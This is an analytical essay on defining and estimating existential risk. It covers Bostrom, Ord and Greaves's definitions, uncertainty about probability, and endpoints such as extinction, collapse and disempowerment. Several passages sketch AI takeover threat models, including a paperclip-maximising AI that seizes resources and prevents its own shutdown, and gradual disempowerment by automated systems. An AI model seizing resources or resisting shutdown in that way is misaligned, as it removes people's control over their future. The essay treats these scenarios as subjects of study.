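# Existential risk and realised existential catastrophe: assessing a danger whose probability cannot be measured

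## What existential risk means, and what it means not to know its probability

An existential risk is a present possibility that humanity will permanently lose its long-term potential, through extinction or otherwise. An existential catastrophe, which some writers call an existential failure, is that loss once it has happened. The two differ as an unsafe bridge differs from a fallen one. An engineer who finds deep cracks in a road bridge's girders can rightly call it dangerous while traffic is still crossing. If the council then repairs it and it never falls, she was not mistaken. The fact that the bridge stood through last winter does not make it safe either.

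Humans have always faced some existential risks, such as asteroid impacts. Most people who study the subject now worry more about the ones humans create, among them nuclear war, engineered diseases and advanced artificial intelligence. An engineer assessing a bridge can look up how often bridges in similar condition have collapsed, but there is no comparable record of new technologies ending civilisations. It is an open question whether the lack of such a record weakens the case for concern, leaves it intact, or changes only what people should do about the risk. The answer depends a good deal on what "existential" and "probability" mean.

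### The definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its present sense in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), where he called a risk existential if the bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted risks by how many people they affect, from one person to everyone, and by how severe the harm is. Endurable harm leaves its victims able to recover or cope, while terminal harm kills them or cripples them for good. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

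Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept both halves of the definition but reworded them. The first became "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life", and the second became "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". "Premature" excludes extinction after humanity has achieved a good part of what it could have, for instance when the universe runs down, which Bostrom counts as a success. "Desirable" adds a value judgement, so a rich and technically advanced future can now qualify as a catastrophe if it is bad enough. People who disagree about what is good will disagree about which futures qualify. Bostrom accepts this and says that the concept is partly evaluative.

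Both of his formulas define the risk, whereas Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines the loss first. He calls an existential catastrophe "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk a risk that threatens such destruction. Having a separate name for the event prevents confusion. The research group Convergence Analysis, in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, points to a paper by Millett and Snyder-Beattie whose model gives each global pandemic from a certain kind of research a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". This could mean that one such pandemic in ten thousand ends humanity, or that one in ten thousand carries some risk of ending it. The second reading is the literal one, but it makes little sense because any global pandemic carries some risk of ending humanity, however small.

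Ord also replaced "Earth-originating intelligent life" with "humanity". He explained in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Precipice* (2020) that if humans died out and another intelligent species later evolved on Earth, the older wording would technically cover that species, and he did not want to count it. He does count successors to humanity, including digital ones, provided they could fulfil the potential that humans have now. By potential he means, roughly, the value of the best futures realistically open to us. How to make that precise is disputed. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves rejects the simplest way to avoid the problem, which is to define existential catastrophe as human extinction.

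Extinction is only one of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk. He defines them in relation to "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity, for example after the impact of a large asteroid.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity. A stable world regime might block all further technological change and use surveillance to make its own overthrow impossible.
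- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of the possible value and is beyond repair. Machines might replace people and run a wealthy civilisation without being conscious, so that nobody is there to enjoy it.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then loses them, perhaps to hostile extraterrestrials. Bostrom includes this class for completeness, since people alive now can do little about it beyond getting the earlier stages right.

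Bostrom has four types of existential catastrophe and Ord has three: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world whose civilisation survives in a terrible form. Ord describes all three as lock-in, meaning that humanity is stuck with a bad set of futures. This can happen quietly, and Ord, quoted by Convergence Analysis, compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the time, but the damage to the rest of its life may already be permanent.

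### Existential and global catastrophic risk

A global catastrophic risk is broader than an existential risk, and loosely means any risk of serious damage to human well-being worldwide. One stricter definition requires a single disaster that kills at least a tenth of the people on Earth. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that the Black Death may have met this definition. It killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, but European civilisation did not collapse, and Ord concludes that it posed no existential risk.

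In a 1984 passage that Bostrom quotes, the philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit held that the difference between the two wars is very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people believe the opposite. If 99% of today's roughly eight billion people died, about 80 million would survive, and their descendants might rebuild. If everyone died, the loss would also include all the history that could have followed, on a planet that should stay habitable for another billion years or so.

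Bostrom puts that history at 10<sup>16</sup> lives, assuming that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, each for about a century. This leaves out any settlement of space. So a war that kills 99% of people is a global catastrophe, but it is an existential one only if the survivors never recover.

Parfit's ranking rests on the moral premise that the absence of people who would otherwise have lived is a loss. Not everyone accepts this. The philosopher James Lenman, whom Bostrom cites, has argued that it largely does not matter when humankind dies out, as long as it is not too soon. Bostrom answers that people can reach a similar conclusion to Parfit's for other reasons, such as loyalty to a shared human project that earlier generations began. His definition also does not require an existential catastrophe to be bad all things considered. He thinks one would usually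 be terrible, but could even be a blessing if it prevented a worse one. Someone who rejects Parfit's ranking can therefore still use the category and argue about how much weight it deserves.

### What "the risk is 1%" means

Someone who says that the risk of an existential catastrophe this century is 1% may be reporting her credence, or degree of belief. She is then as confident of the catastrophe as she would be of drawing the one black ball from an urn with ninety-nine white ones. Someone else may say 10%, and both may be reporting their credences accurately. Ord's figure of one in six for the coming century is mainly a credence. Bostrom says that estimates of about that size "rely heavily on subjective judgment".

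Or she may be making a claim about evidential probability, the degree to which the available evidence supports the prediction. She can then be sincere and still be wrong, because she may have overlooked a relevant finding or given too much weight to a weak one. Bostrom's 2013 paper uses probability in roughly this sense, as the credence that an ideally reasonable observer should have given what is currently known. (His earlier paper used the phrase "best current subjective estimate", which depends slightly more on the person making the estimate.) Probability in this sense changes as evidence comes in, even if nothing else in the world does. Bostrom gives the example of a cave that may or may not contain a hungry lion. The cave is unsafe for anyone who cannot tell whether the lion is there, even if the cave is in fact empty.

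The third possibility is objective chance. On this reading, the 1% is a fact about the world, as one half is a fact about a fair coin, and it would be the same if nobody had ever thought about it. We can estimate a coin's chance by tossing it many times, but we cannot run repeated trials of a catastrophe that can happen only once.

*Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), by the economist Frank Knight, distinguishes these senses with an example. An urn holds red and black balls. One man knows only that; a second knows that there are three red balls for every black one. If they have to bet, the first must treat the two colours as equally likely, while the second puts red at 75%. Even the 75% depends on incomplete knowledge, because someone who knew every cause at work in the draw would know which ball was coming, and for him no probability would remain. Knight did not think that probability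 was only a name for ignorance, and suspected that some events really are undetermined. He still granted that the first man has to bet on what he knows.

The first test of an atomic bomb is a historical case of the same kind. Some people had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom notes that this is now known to have been physically impossible, so the objective chance was zero. He still calls the test the first man-made existential risk, because the probability was above zero given what was known at the time. That seems right if the purpose of talking about risk is to guide decisions, since the people deciding could not use what physicists learned later. But if any probability above zero is enough, almost anything qualifies, and calling something an existential risk gives a decision-maker little information without an account of how strongly the evidence supports the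 claim.

An assessor mostly needs probability in the evidential sense. A credence with no evidence behind it gives other people nothing to examine, and the objective chance of an unprecedented event, if there is one, cannot be determined.

### Uncertainty that nobody can measure

Evidence sometimes supports a precise probability and sometimes falls far short of one. Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the rest. He distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. The first is calculation, as with a perfect die. The second is counting past cases, as an insurer does with house fires, whose probability nobody can calculate. The third, which Knight calls an estimate, applies when there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory. Other firms' past expansions resemble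 this one too loosely to establish the odds, so he forms an opinion and often also judges how far to trust it.

Knight recognised that the boundary between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty is blurred, because nothing is wholly unlike everything else. The danger from asteroids is partly measurable. According to a figure in Bostrom's 2002 paper, a body at least a kilometre across strikes the Earth about once in half a million years, or roughly one chance in 5,000 per century. But there is no record of past impacts on human societies from which to estimate whether such an impact would kill everybody. For a superintelligent machine built with the wrong goals, another danger on Bostrom's list, there is not even a record of how often the event occurs. In Knight's terms, most of the existential risks that people now worry about are therefore uncertainties rather than risks.

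Measurement is useful to an insurer because he can pool cases. He cannot say which house will burn, but across thousands of houses the losses become a regular cost. Humanity has only one future, so it cannot do the same. Knight said that when only a single case is at issue, people act the same way whether or not the uncertainty is measurable, because they turn their opinion into a fraction anyway and feel about it as they would about any other odds. He doubted that sensible people often treat a case as wholly isolated, and the only exception he allowed was a decision that puts a person's whole fortune or life at stake. An existential risk is such a case for all of humanity. Knight's distinction therefore gives little support to ignoring a danger until someone has measured it, and it gives no assurance that anyone's estimate is good.

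Researchers who study long-range policy use a wider term. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the research institute RAND, speak of deep uncertainty where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things:

1. which model describes how the main driving forces interact;
2. which probability distributions to put on the key variables;
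3. how to value the possible outcomes.

Uncertainty is deep even when every party has a confident number, if the numbers conflict and nothing available to the parties can settle the matter. The third item goes beyond Knight's distinction and bears directly on Bostrom's later classes. Two people could agree on every fact about a future of unconscious machines and on its exact probability, and still disagree about whether it would be a loss.

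Deep uncertainty is less than total ignorance. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, in *Deep Uncertainty*, describe five levels between complete certainty and knowing nothing. Most existential risks fall between those extremes, because people know something about their mechanisms and little about their frequencies. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that under such conditions advice built on predictions can often undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions. His objection is to a method of giving advice and does not change how great the danger is. Difficulty in quantifying a risk does not imply that the risk is negligible, as Bostrom points out, or that it is large.

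An assessor has to begin by specifying the exact outcome at issue, because she may learn little about a permanent dictatorship from evidence about extinction. She then establishes whether that outcome has already happened and, if not, whether a mechanism and some evidence make it a serious possibility. Next, she estimates what she can and allows for the chance that her analysis is wrong. Finally, she chooses a response, and she may have to do so with a range of probabilities instead of a single figure.

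## Specifying the loss whose risk is being assessed

Ord estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century, but journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance that humans will die out. Cremer and Kemp (2021) point out the mistake in *Democratising Risk*. Ord's figure also covers futures in which many people are alive but humanity has permanently lost its prospects, so his estimate for extinction alone must be lower.

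Suppose two assessors hold the same beliefs about the next hundred years. Both think there is a 0.2% chance that humanity dies out, and a further 1.3% chance that people survive but permanently lose either control of their future or the ability to rebuild a civilisation. When a minister asks them for "the existential risk", one says 0.2%, because she counts only extinction, and the other says 1.5%, because he counts both outcomes. Their answers differ by a factor of more than seven, but no evidence could reconcile them, because the assessors already agree about the facts. Conversely, if both had said 1% but meant different losses, the minister might have wrongly thought that one estimate confirmed the other.

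An assessor first has to choose an endpoint, the exact outcome whose probability she will estimate. Greaves compares four ways to define the endpoint: extinction, value actually lost, expected value lost, and potential lost.

### Extinction

The simplest endpoint is the extinction of *Homo sapiens*, but this includes some events that nobody needs to fear. Bostrom's word "premature" excludes extinction at the end of the universe, but *Homo sapiens* might evolve into another species long before then. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres (2015) imagines natural selection turning us into a wiser and more altruistic species over millions of years. Our own species would then be extinct, although the change looks desirable, a difficulty Torres calls the problem of good extinction.

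Greaves deals with such cases by widening the group that has to die out, and arrives at the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". People who had moved to other planets would count as survivors, but an unrelated alien civilisation would not.

Widening the group creates the opposite problem, which Torres calls bad extinction. Suppose someone uploads a religious extremist's mind to a computer. The mind copies itself, and the copies become far more intelligent than we are, kill every human being, and go on to settle the galaxy and live happily. Earth-originating intelligent life has survived, but most people would still call this a catastrophe. Torres tentatively suggests defining the group as the present population or any future one that we care about. This definition handles both cases, but it depends on what "we" value.

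The extinction endpoint also leaves out catastrophes that people survive. Greaves lists a nuclear war or pandemic after which a small population lives at subsistence level and never recovers, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, and climate change that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, describe an inescapable totalitarian regime that lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Under the extinction definition, the eruption is the catastrophe, even though most of the damage was done when the regime took over. They still recommend the term "extinction risk" wherever it fits, because everyone understands it.

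Greaves uses extinction as her yardstick, defining an existential catastrophe as any event roughly as bad as premature extinction, or worse. She accepts that people who do not think extinction would be enormously bad would need a different yardstick. They may care much more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness, or believe that humans do other animals more harm than good, but they can still dread a permanent tyranny.

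### Value lost, in fact and in expectation

On the second definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves defines that value as what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. It therefore excludes the pleasures of aliens who don't know we exist.

Under this definition, nobody can be sure at the time whether an existential catastrophe has happened. A world dictatorship might look permanent but collapse after ten years, in which case its arrival was never an existential catastrophe. People could still talk about the risk of an existential catastrophe, since they could estimate how likely the dictatorship was to last.

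The definition also includes some innocent events. Suppose a man helps a stranger across the road. The delay changes which children the stranger has, and a century later one of their descendants founds a permanent tyranny. Helping the stranger then counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but not obviously wrong. Counting such acts as catastrophes would not give anyone a reason to stop helping strangers, because refusing to help is just as likely to have such effects.

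A better way to exclude the man's good deed is to count only losses that someone could reasonably have predicted, which already comes close to defining the catastrophe by expected value. Another rule would count only the harm contained in the event itself, such as the deaths in the Boxing Day tsunami. That would exclude the good deed, but it would also exclude extinction, because most of what extinction destroys lies in the centuries that would have followed.

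Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In Greaves's version, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

*E* − *E*<sub>C</sub> > α × (*E* − *E*<sub>X</sub>)

Here *E* is the expected value of the future as things stand, *E*<sub>C</sub> is the expected value if C happens, and *E*<sub>X</sub> is the expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. The left-hand side is the loss from C. The bracket on the right is the value of humanity's future, and α is the fraction of that value an event must destroy to count.

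Suppose the future has an expected value of 100, and would be worth 20 without people because other animals would go on living. Humanity's future is then worth 80. If α is 90%, an event must reduce that value by more than 72 to be an existential catastrophe. If α is 50%, a reduction of more than 40 is enough. Greaves considers both fractions reasonable, and she leaves α vague because the concept itself is vague. But an assessor who wants to publish a numerical estimate must choose a value for α, because a disaster that causes a loss of 60 counts towards the total risk if α is 50% but not if it is 90%.

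An event can be evidence of a loss without causing it. If people discovered that the dictatorship they lived under could never fall, they would have to think much less of their prospects, although the discovery itself had done no damage. Greaves would rather not call this discovery a catastrophe, so she interprets "on the supposition that C happens" using counterfactual imaging. In this method, the assessor supposes that C happens, works out what C would cause, and leaves other beliefs unchanged. The assessor's belief about whether the regime can fall then stays the same, so the discovery does not count as a catastrophe.

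The probabilities in *E* are evidential, which leads to an odd result for catastrophes that everyone already knows about. If a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010, the evidence in 2023 already includes the takeover, so supposing that it happened lowers nothing. Greaves suggests judging the takeover by the evidence people had beforehand.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord use objective probabilities instead. They define a catastrophe as a large fall in expected value between two dates, regardless of what anyone knew. President Kennedy may have had something like an objective chance in mind when he put the danger of all-out war in the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Greaves sees the appeal of this approach but finds it unclear which theory should supply the chances, because a physicist, a psychologist and a student of politics would see the same crisis differently.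 She leans towards evidential probability but doesn't claim to have settled the matter.

### Potential, and a dictatorship with a way out

Bostrom and Ord both define the loss as a loss of potential. The most literal reading of "potential" is the value of the best future still possible. Greaves tests this reading with a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it very likely to last as long as humanity does. People have about a 1% chance of overthrowing it.

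Suppose the future was worth 100 before the takeover. It will be worth 100 again if people overthrow the regime, and 0 if they fail. After the takeover, its expected value is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1, while the best possible future is still worth 100. If potential is measured by the best possible future, humanity has lost none of it. If it is measured by expected value, humanity has lost 99%, which is enough to count as an existential catastrophe even if α is 90%.

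Humanity's potential, in the literal sense, might never fall. Greaves points out that hardly anything is strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity.

Greaves objects to counting only realistic possibilities, because what makes a possibility realistic is how probable it is, and if probability matters at all, it is hard to see why it should matter only at a cut-off. With a cut-off of 1%, a regime with a 1.1% chance of falling would leave humanity's potential intact, while one with a 0.9% chance would destroy it. If every future instead counts in proportion to its probability, the result is expected value.

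Greaves also considers a reading that Ord discusses, on which potential is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. She rejects it because in many of the catastrophes that worry people, humanity does not follow that course. For example, a dictatorship might fall if everyone refused to obey it at once. On this reading, humanity would still have most of its potential under that dictatorship, even though nobody expects everyone to refuse.

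She concludes that "potential", properly understood, amounts to expected value, and that it would be less confusing to say "expected value". She does not claim that the argument is conclusive. It also does not require everyone to accept expected value as a guide to decisions, because people who prefer another measure of uncertain prospects can use that measure in the formula instead.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had proposed a similar definition in 2015, defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They too reached it by considering a regime with a slight chance of escape. Bostrom's definition doesn't make clear whether the takeover by such a regime is an existential catastrophe. Excluding it would leave out something we should try to prevent for exactly the same reasons, but including it would mean calling the loss permanent even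 though people might later escape.

Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, one regime can cause two existential catastrophes. The takeover reduces the expected value from 100 to 1, and if the hope of escape later disappears, it falls from 1 to 0. The second loss is small compared with the original 100, but it removes all the expected value that remained. If people escape, the expected value rises from 1 to 100. They call this an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

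This works well as an account of what to prevent, but it complicates estimating the risk. The probability that at least one existential catastrophe happens this century differs from the probability that humanity ends the century without prospects, because a takeover followed by a successful revolt counts only towards the first.

Greaves's final definition adds the condition that the loss of expected value must be permanent as well as large. This excludes a case she imagines in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment and leave no descendants. After 2200, life returns to normal. If there are enough victims, the loss of expected value is as great as in extinction. Greaves admits that the case is unrealistic, but suggests excluding it to keep attention on the dangers people actually face.

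Torres had objected that "permanent" is too strong, because it excludes a civilisation that is crippled for a billion years and then recovers. The objection has less force against Greaves if "permanent" means that the event worsens humanity's prospects for the whole of its future, judging by the evidence at the time. If it meant that recovery was impossible, her own example of a dictatorship would not qualify either.

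### Conditions for a viable future

Nobody can look up the expected value of the future. An assessor can, however, look for evidence about whether people would still be alive after some event, whether they could rebuild, and whether they could still change course. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a preprint from October 2026, define existential outcomes in these terms. They distinguish three endpoints:

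- Human extinction: no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- Irreversible civilisational collapse: the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation is gone for good, though people may survive.
- Permanent human disempowerment: people have lost all meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, along with any realistic way to regain it. They may be numerous and prosperous.

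Survivors who rebuilt a viable civilisation would have recovered, even if its institutions and technologies differed from today's. Meaningful influence requires that people can, in practice, challenge important decisions and revise the arrangements under which machines act, but not that they supervise every machine. For example, a country that lets software run its power grid has lost influence only if it can no longer take the task back.

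Each endpoint needs its own evidence. A disaster could kill billions without causing extinction, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain how the disaster would reach people who are scattered across the world and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees. The hard part of predicting irreversible collapse is explaining why the survivors could never reorganise. Disempowerment might not involve a disaster. People could hand one decision after another to automated systems, each time for good reasons, until the institutions through which they might have objected no longer worked.

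The endpoints can also overlap, because people might lose both their civilisation and their influence in the same future. An assessor who gives each of the three endpoints a probability of 1% therefore cannot add these to get a total risk of 3%.

Sienicki and Sienicki divide the total risk according to whether or not a civilisation-scale catastrophe takes place:

total risk = *P*(catastrophe) × *P*(permanent endpoint, given the catastrophe) + *P*(permanent endpoint without the catastrophe)

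The middle term is the probability that a catastrophe proves irrecoverable. The source gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. If there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe this century, and a 10% chance that such a catastrophe ends in extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment, this route contributes 5% × 10% = 0.5% to the total risk. Adding a 1% chance that people permanently lose their influence without any acute catastrophe brings the total to 1.5%. Two-thirds of that comes from the second route, which an assessment limited to disasters would miss.

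The formula follows from the rules of probability and does not assume that the causes are independent, but all the terms must refer to the same catastrophe and the same period. It is also easy to misuse when judging a policy. Suppose a safety programme reduces the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 2%, mainly by preventing disasters from which people would have recovered anyway. The disasters that remain are worse on average, so the chance of permanent loss given a catastrophe might rise from 0.1 to 0.2. The contribution of catastrophes to the risk of permanent loss would still fall, from 0.5% to 0.4%, but someone who looked only at recoverability would think that the programme had done harm.

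Splitting the risk shows where the evidence is thin, though it does not make any of the numbers known. Historical disasters provide some evidence about recovery, although Sienicki and Sienicki warn that past recovery does not guarantee future recovery. There is hardly any record of societies permanently losing control to their own machines, so the 1% in the example rests mostly on argument.

### Whose idea of a good future?

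Cremer and Kemp object to any definition of existential risk based on lost value, because it ties the subject to the ideals of a particular group. This group believes that it would be valuable for humans to become something more than human, that we should maximise total well-being, and that the best choices are often those with the best effects on the very distant future. Cremer and Kemp call this combination of beliefs the techno-utopian approach.

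Cremer and Kemp's clearest example concerns permanent stagnation, one of Bostrom's classes of existential risk. Imagine that people live sustainably and as equals for the next billion years without any major technical progress. Under Bostrom's definition, both this future and extinction in a nuclear war next year are existential catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp suspect that most people would find it strange to put the two in one category. They also cite a survey in which under a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, a broader group than those who want to maximise total well-being. They accept that an unpopular view can be right, but they worry about relying on it to make decisions for everyone.

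More abstract definitions do not satisfy them either. In their view, leaving "value" or "potential" undefined hides the author's ideals without removing them. They say Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and reflect on what its potential is afterwards, and they ask how anyone could know humanity was safe before deciding what would count as a loss. Ord could answer that some losses are bad on almost any view. They grant this for extinction but expect much less agreement about other losses.

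Cremer and Kemp propose studying what causes catastrophes and extinction separately from the ethical questions of whether extinction would be bad and which forms of society are good. They keep this proposal in the published version, Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*.

Greaves considers whether to define existential catastrophe in purely descriptive terms, though she does not discuss Cremer and Kemp. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had suggested to her that this might have advantages, for instance among scientists who avoid the language of value. She is not convinced, because people discuss these events precisely because they would be so bad. She would use that judgement to choose which events to study, and scientists could then analyse them in neutral terms. A descriptive definition does not end moral disagreement either, since people who agree on which events qualify may still disagree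 about how bad those events are. An evaluative definition moves the disagreement to which events qualify, because only terrible events can.

Greaves also observes that people who write descriptive definitions use their own values and beliefs to decide what to include. Sienicki and Sienicki do this with their three endpoints. They acknowledge that classifying disempowerment as existential requires judging which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Someone who would be happy to live under a wise and kind machine might not regard permanent disempowerment as a loss.

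Cremer and Kemp seem right about how to estimate a risk, and Greaves about how to choose which risks to estimate. Two people who disagree about the kindly machine can work together to estimate the probability that it takes over permanently. They cannot do the same for "the loss of humanity's potential", because they would be estimating different things. But deciding that this takeover deserved study, and that many other possible changes did not, already required a value judgement.

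### Futures that are neither saved nor lost

All these definitions divide futures into those that contain an existential catastrophe and those that do not. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Assadi of the research organisation Forethought, argues that this can lead to bad decisions. It criticises Bostrom's rule of thumb "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

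In their main example, terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also fix in place a more authoritarian and less diverse society, making the future 5% less valuable. Maxipok favours the world government. But if a free future is worth 100, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99 without the government and 95 with it.

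MacAskill and Assadi separate the two effects with a formula. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript *b* marks what happens if nobody acts, and *x* what happens if someone takes the action. The change in expected value is then

(*P*<sub>x</sub> − *P*<sub>b</sub>) × *K*<sub>b</sub> + *P*<sub>x</sub> × (*K*<sub>x</sub> − *K*<sub>b</sub>)

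The first term is the gain from a lower risk of catastrophe, here 0.01 × 100 = 1. The second is the change in how good a surviving civilisation is, here 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The government's net effect is therefore a loss of 4.

An assessor could safely ignore the rest of the formula if almost every possible future were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, whatever anyone did. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and examine several arguments for it. One is that any reasonably good civilisation may gradually reach a nearly ideal state. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might deliberately avoid hearing arguments about it. Another is that there may be a limit to how good the future can be, and most surviving civilisations would come close to it. But there seems to be no limit to how bad things can get, so the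 bad futures would still vary enormously.

A third argument is that the best use of resources may be so much better than ordinary uses that a future without it is worth almost nothing. The paper leaves this open. Even if it is true, different groups might control different parts of space, and if 30% of the resources went to the best use, the future would be worth about 30% of the maximum. One reader, commenting on *Against Maxipok*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that dividing space among a vast number of groups might have the opposite effect, because the differences between territories would average out and most futures without extinction would be worth about the same.

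Another commenter defended a weaker assumption, that most of the things that could become fixed and lead humanity away from the best futures might leave less than 10% of the value. These outcomes would therefore count as existential catastrophes, which is roughly what Greaves's formula implies when α is 90%. If the commenter is right, dividing futures into saved and lost is crude but often good enough as a rule of thumb, but nobody has shown how the values of possible futures are distributed.

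The 5% loss in the world government example is well below any threshold that Greaves considers, so it does not count as an existential catastrophe. This is not a fault in the definition, but it shows that the probability of existential catastrophe can leave out much of what a decision puts at stake. MacAskill and Assadi would prefer to work on "grand challenges", which include any event for which the surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

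### What to put in writing

Before estimating anything, an assessor should write down four things.

1. The endpoint. "Existential catastrophe" is too loose, and so is "losing control of AI". She should name the outcome and say who counts as humanity, since the replacement of people by conscious machines might be extinction to one reader and succession to another.
2. The threshold. If she defines the endpoint by value, this is the fraction α. If she defines it by description, she has to say how much capacity or influence people must lose. A parliament that can still amend the rules but never does so is a borderline case, and she should decide it in advance.
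3. Permanence. She should say how small the chance of recovery has to be, and what would show that it is so small. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. An assessor who can only estimate the chance that civilisation has not recovered after two hundred years should report that, and not call it irreversible collapse.
4. The time window. A constant risk of 1% per decade adds up to almost 10% over a century. She also has to say what must happen within the window. In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's story of the regime and the supervolcano, the takeover might fall in this century and the extinction thousands of years later.

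Even careful definitions tend to leave part of the loss unspecified. Forethought's *Better Futures* defines surviving as "avoiding a near-total loss of value this century", which gives an endpoint and a time window but leaves open how near to total the loss must be. A fuller specification might read: "Between 2027 and 2126, people lose every practical means of changing the goals of the AI systems that run their governments and economies, and their chance of ever regaining one is below 1%." If two assessors accept that sentence and still give different probabilities, they disagree about the world rather than the definition, and can compare their evidence.

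## Telling a standing risk from a catastrophe that has happened

Once an assessor has written down her endpoint, she has to ask whether it has already happened. Survival is evidence about the size of a risk, and severe harm can be evidence of a permanent loss, but both are often weaker evidence than they seem. Some people wrongly conclude that nuclear weapons were never much of a danger because humanity has survived eighty years of them, while others wrongly conclude from a disaster or a frightening accident that the future is lost.

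### When the loss happens

In a case Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But the dictators have AI technology that makes their rule permanent. Only their inner circle knows this, so everyone else might go on hoping for as long as humanity lasts.

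The catastrophe in this story is the takeover, even if people discover only thirty years later that the regime cannot fall. Until then, an assessor outside the inner circle could only estimate the probability that the catastrophe had already happened. Suppose she put it at 40%, and thought there was a 10% chance that the regime would become permanent if it wasn't already. Her total probability of catastrophe is then 40% + 60% × 10% = 46%. She should report the two parts separately, because people can still reduce only the 6%.

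The takeover at least has a clear date. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts abrupt, "decisive" catastrophes like this one with "accumulative" ones. The standard example of a decisive AI catastrophe is a superintelligent machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It acquires computers, which make it more capable, and then uses its new abilities to acquire factories and power stations. It also stops people from switching it off, since being switched off would mean fewer paperclips. Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, thinks any true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

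In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms from many AI systems weaken society until something triggers an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, governments watch their citizens constantly, and convincing forgeries are so common that people can hardly hold a rational public debate. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments are too busy with crises at home to work together, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

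Even this catastrophe has a triggering event, so a historian could date the collapse. But a healthier society might have got through the same blackout, which suggests that much of the loss came earlier. Greaves's formula can't be used to settle how much earlier, because its result depends on how we divide the decline into events. Suppose that a good future is worth 100 and a collapsed one is worth nothing, and that humanity's chance of a good future falls by ten percentage points in each decade of a century, from 100% to zero. The formula compares each loss with the value that remained just before it. If an event must destroy more than half of that value to count, only the last decade qualifies, because it destroys all of the remaining 10. By then, 90 have already gone. If we treat the whole century as one event, however, that event destroyed all 100. For a decline like this, an assessor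 will learn more by tracking the chance of a good future than by looking for the day humanity lost it.

So many interacting harms may be very hard to track. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody can do it, and replies that a model which ignores the interactions is less realistic. She recommends monitoring several parts of society for early signs of instability. This seems sensible, but she doesn't say where the critical thresholds lie or which signs would reveal them, so an assessor who accepts her hypothesis knows roughly where to look but can't tell whether society has passed the point of no return.

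### Severe harm and recovery

Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected than any earlier one, so a failure in one region can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. This explains how a collapse, unlike past ones, might reach everyone, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. The pandemic disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide, but not permanently.

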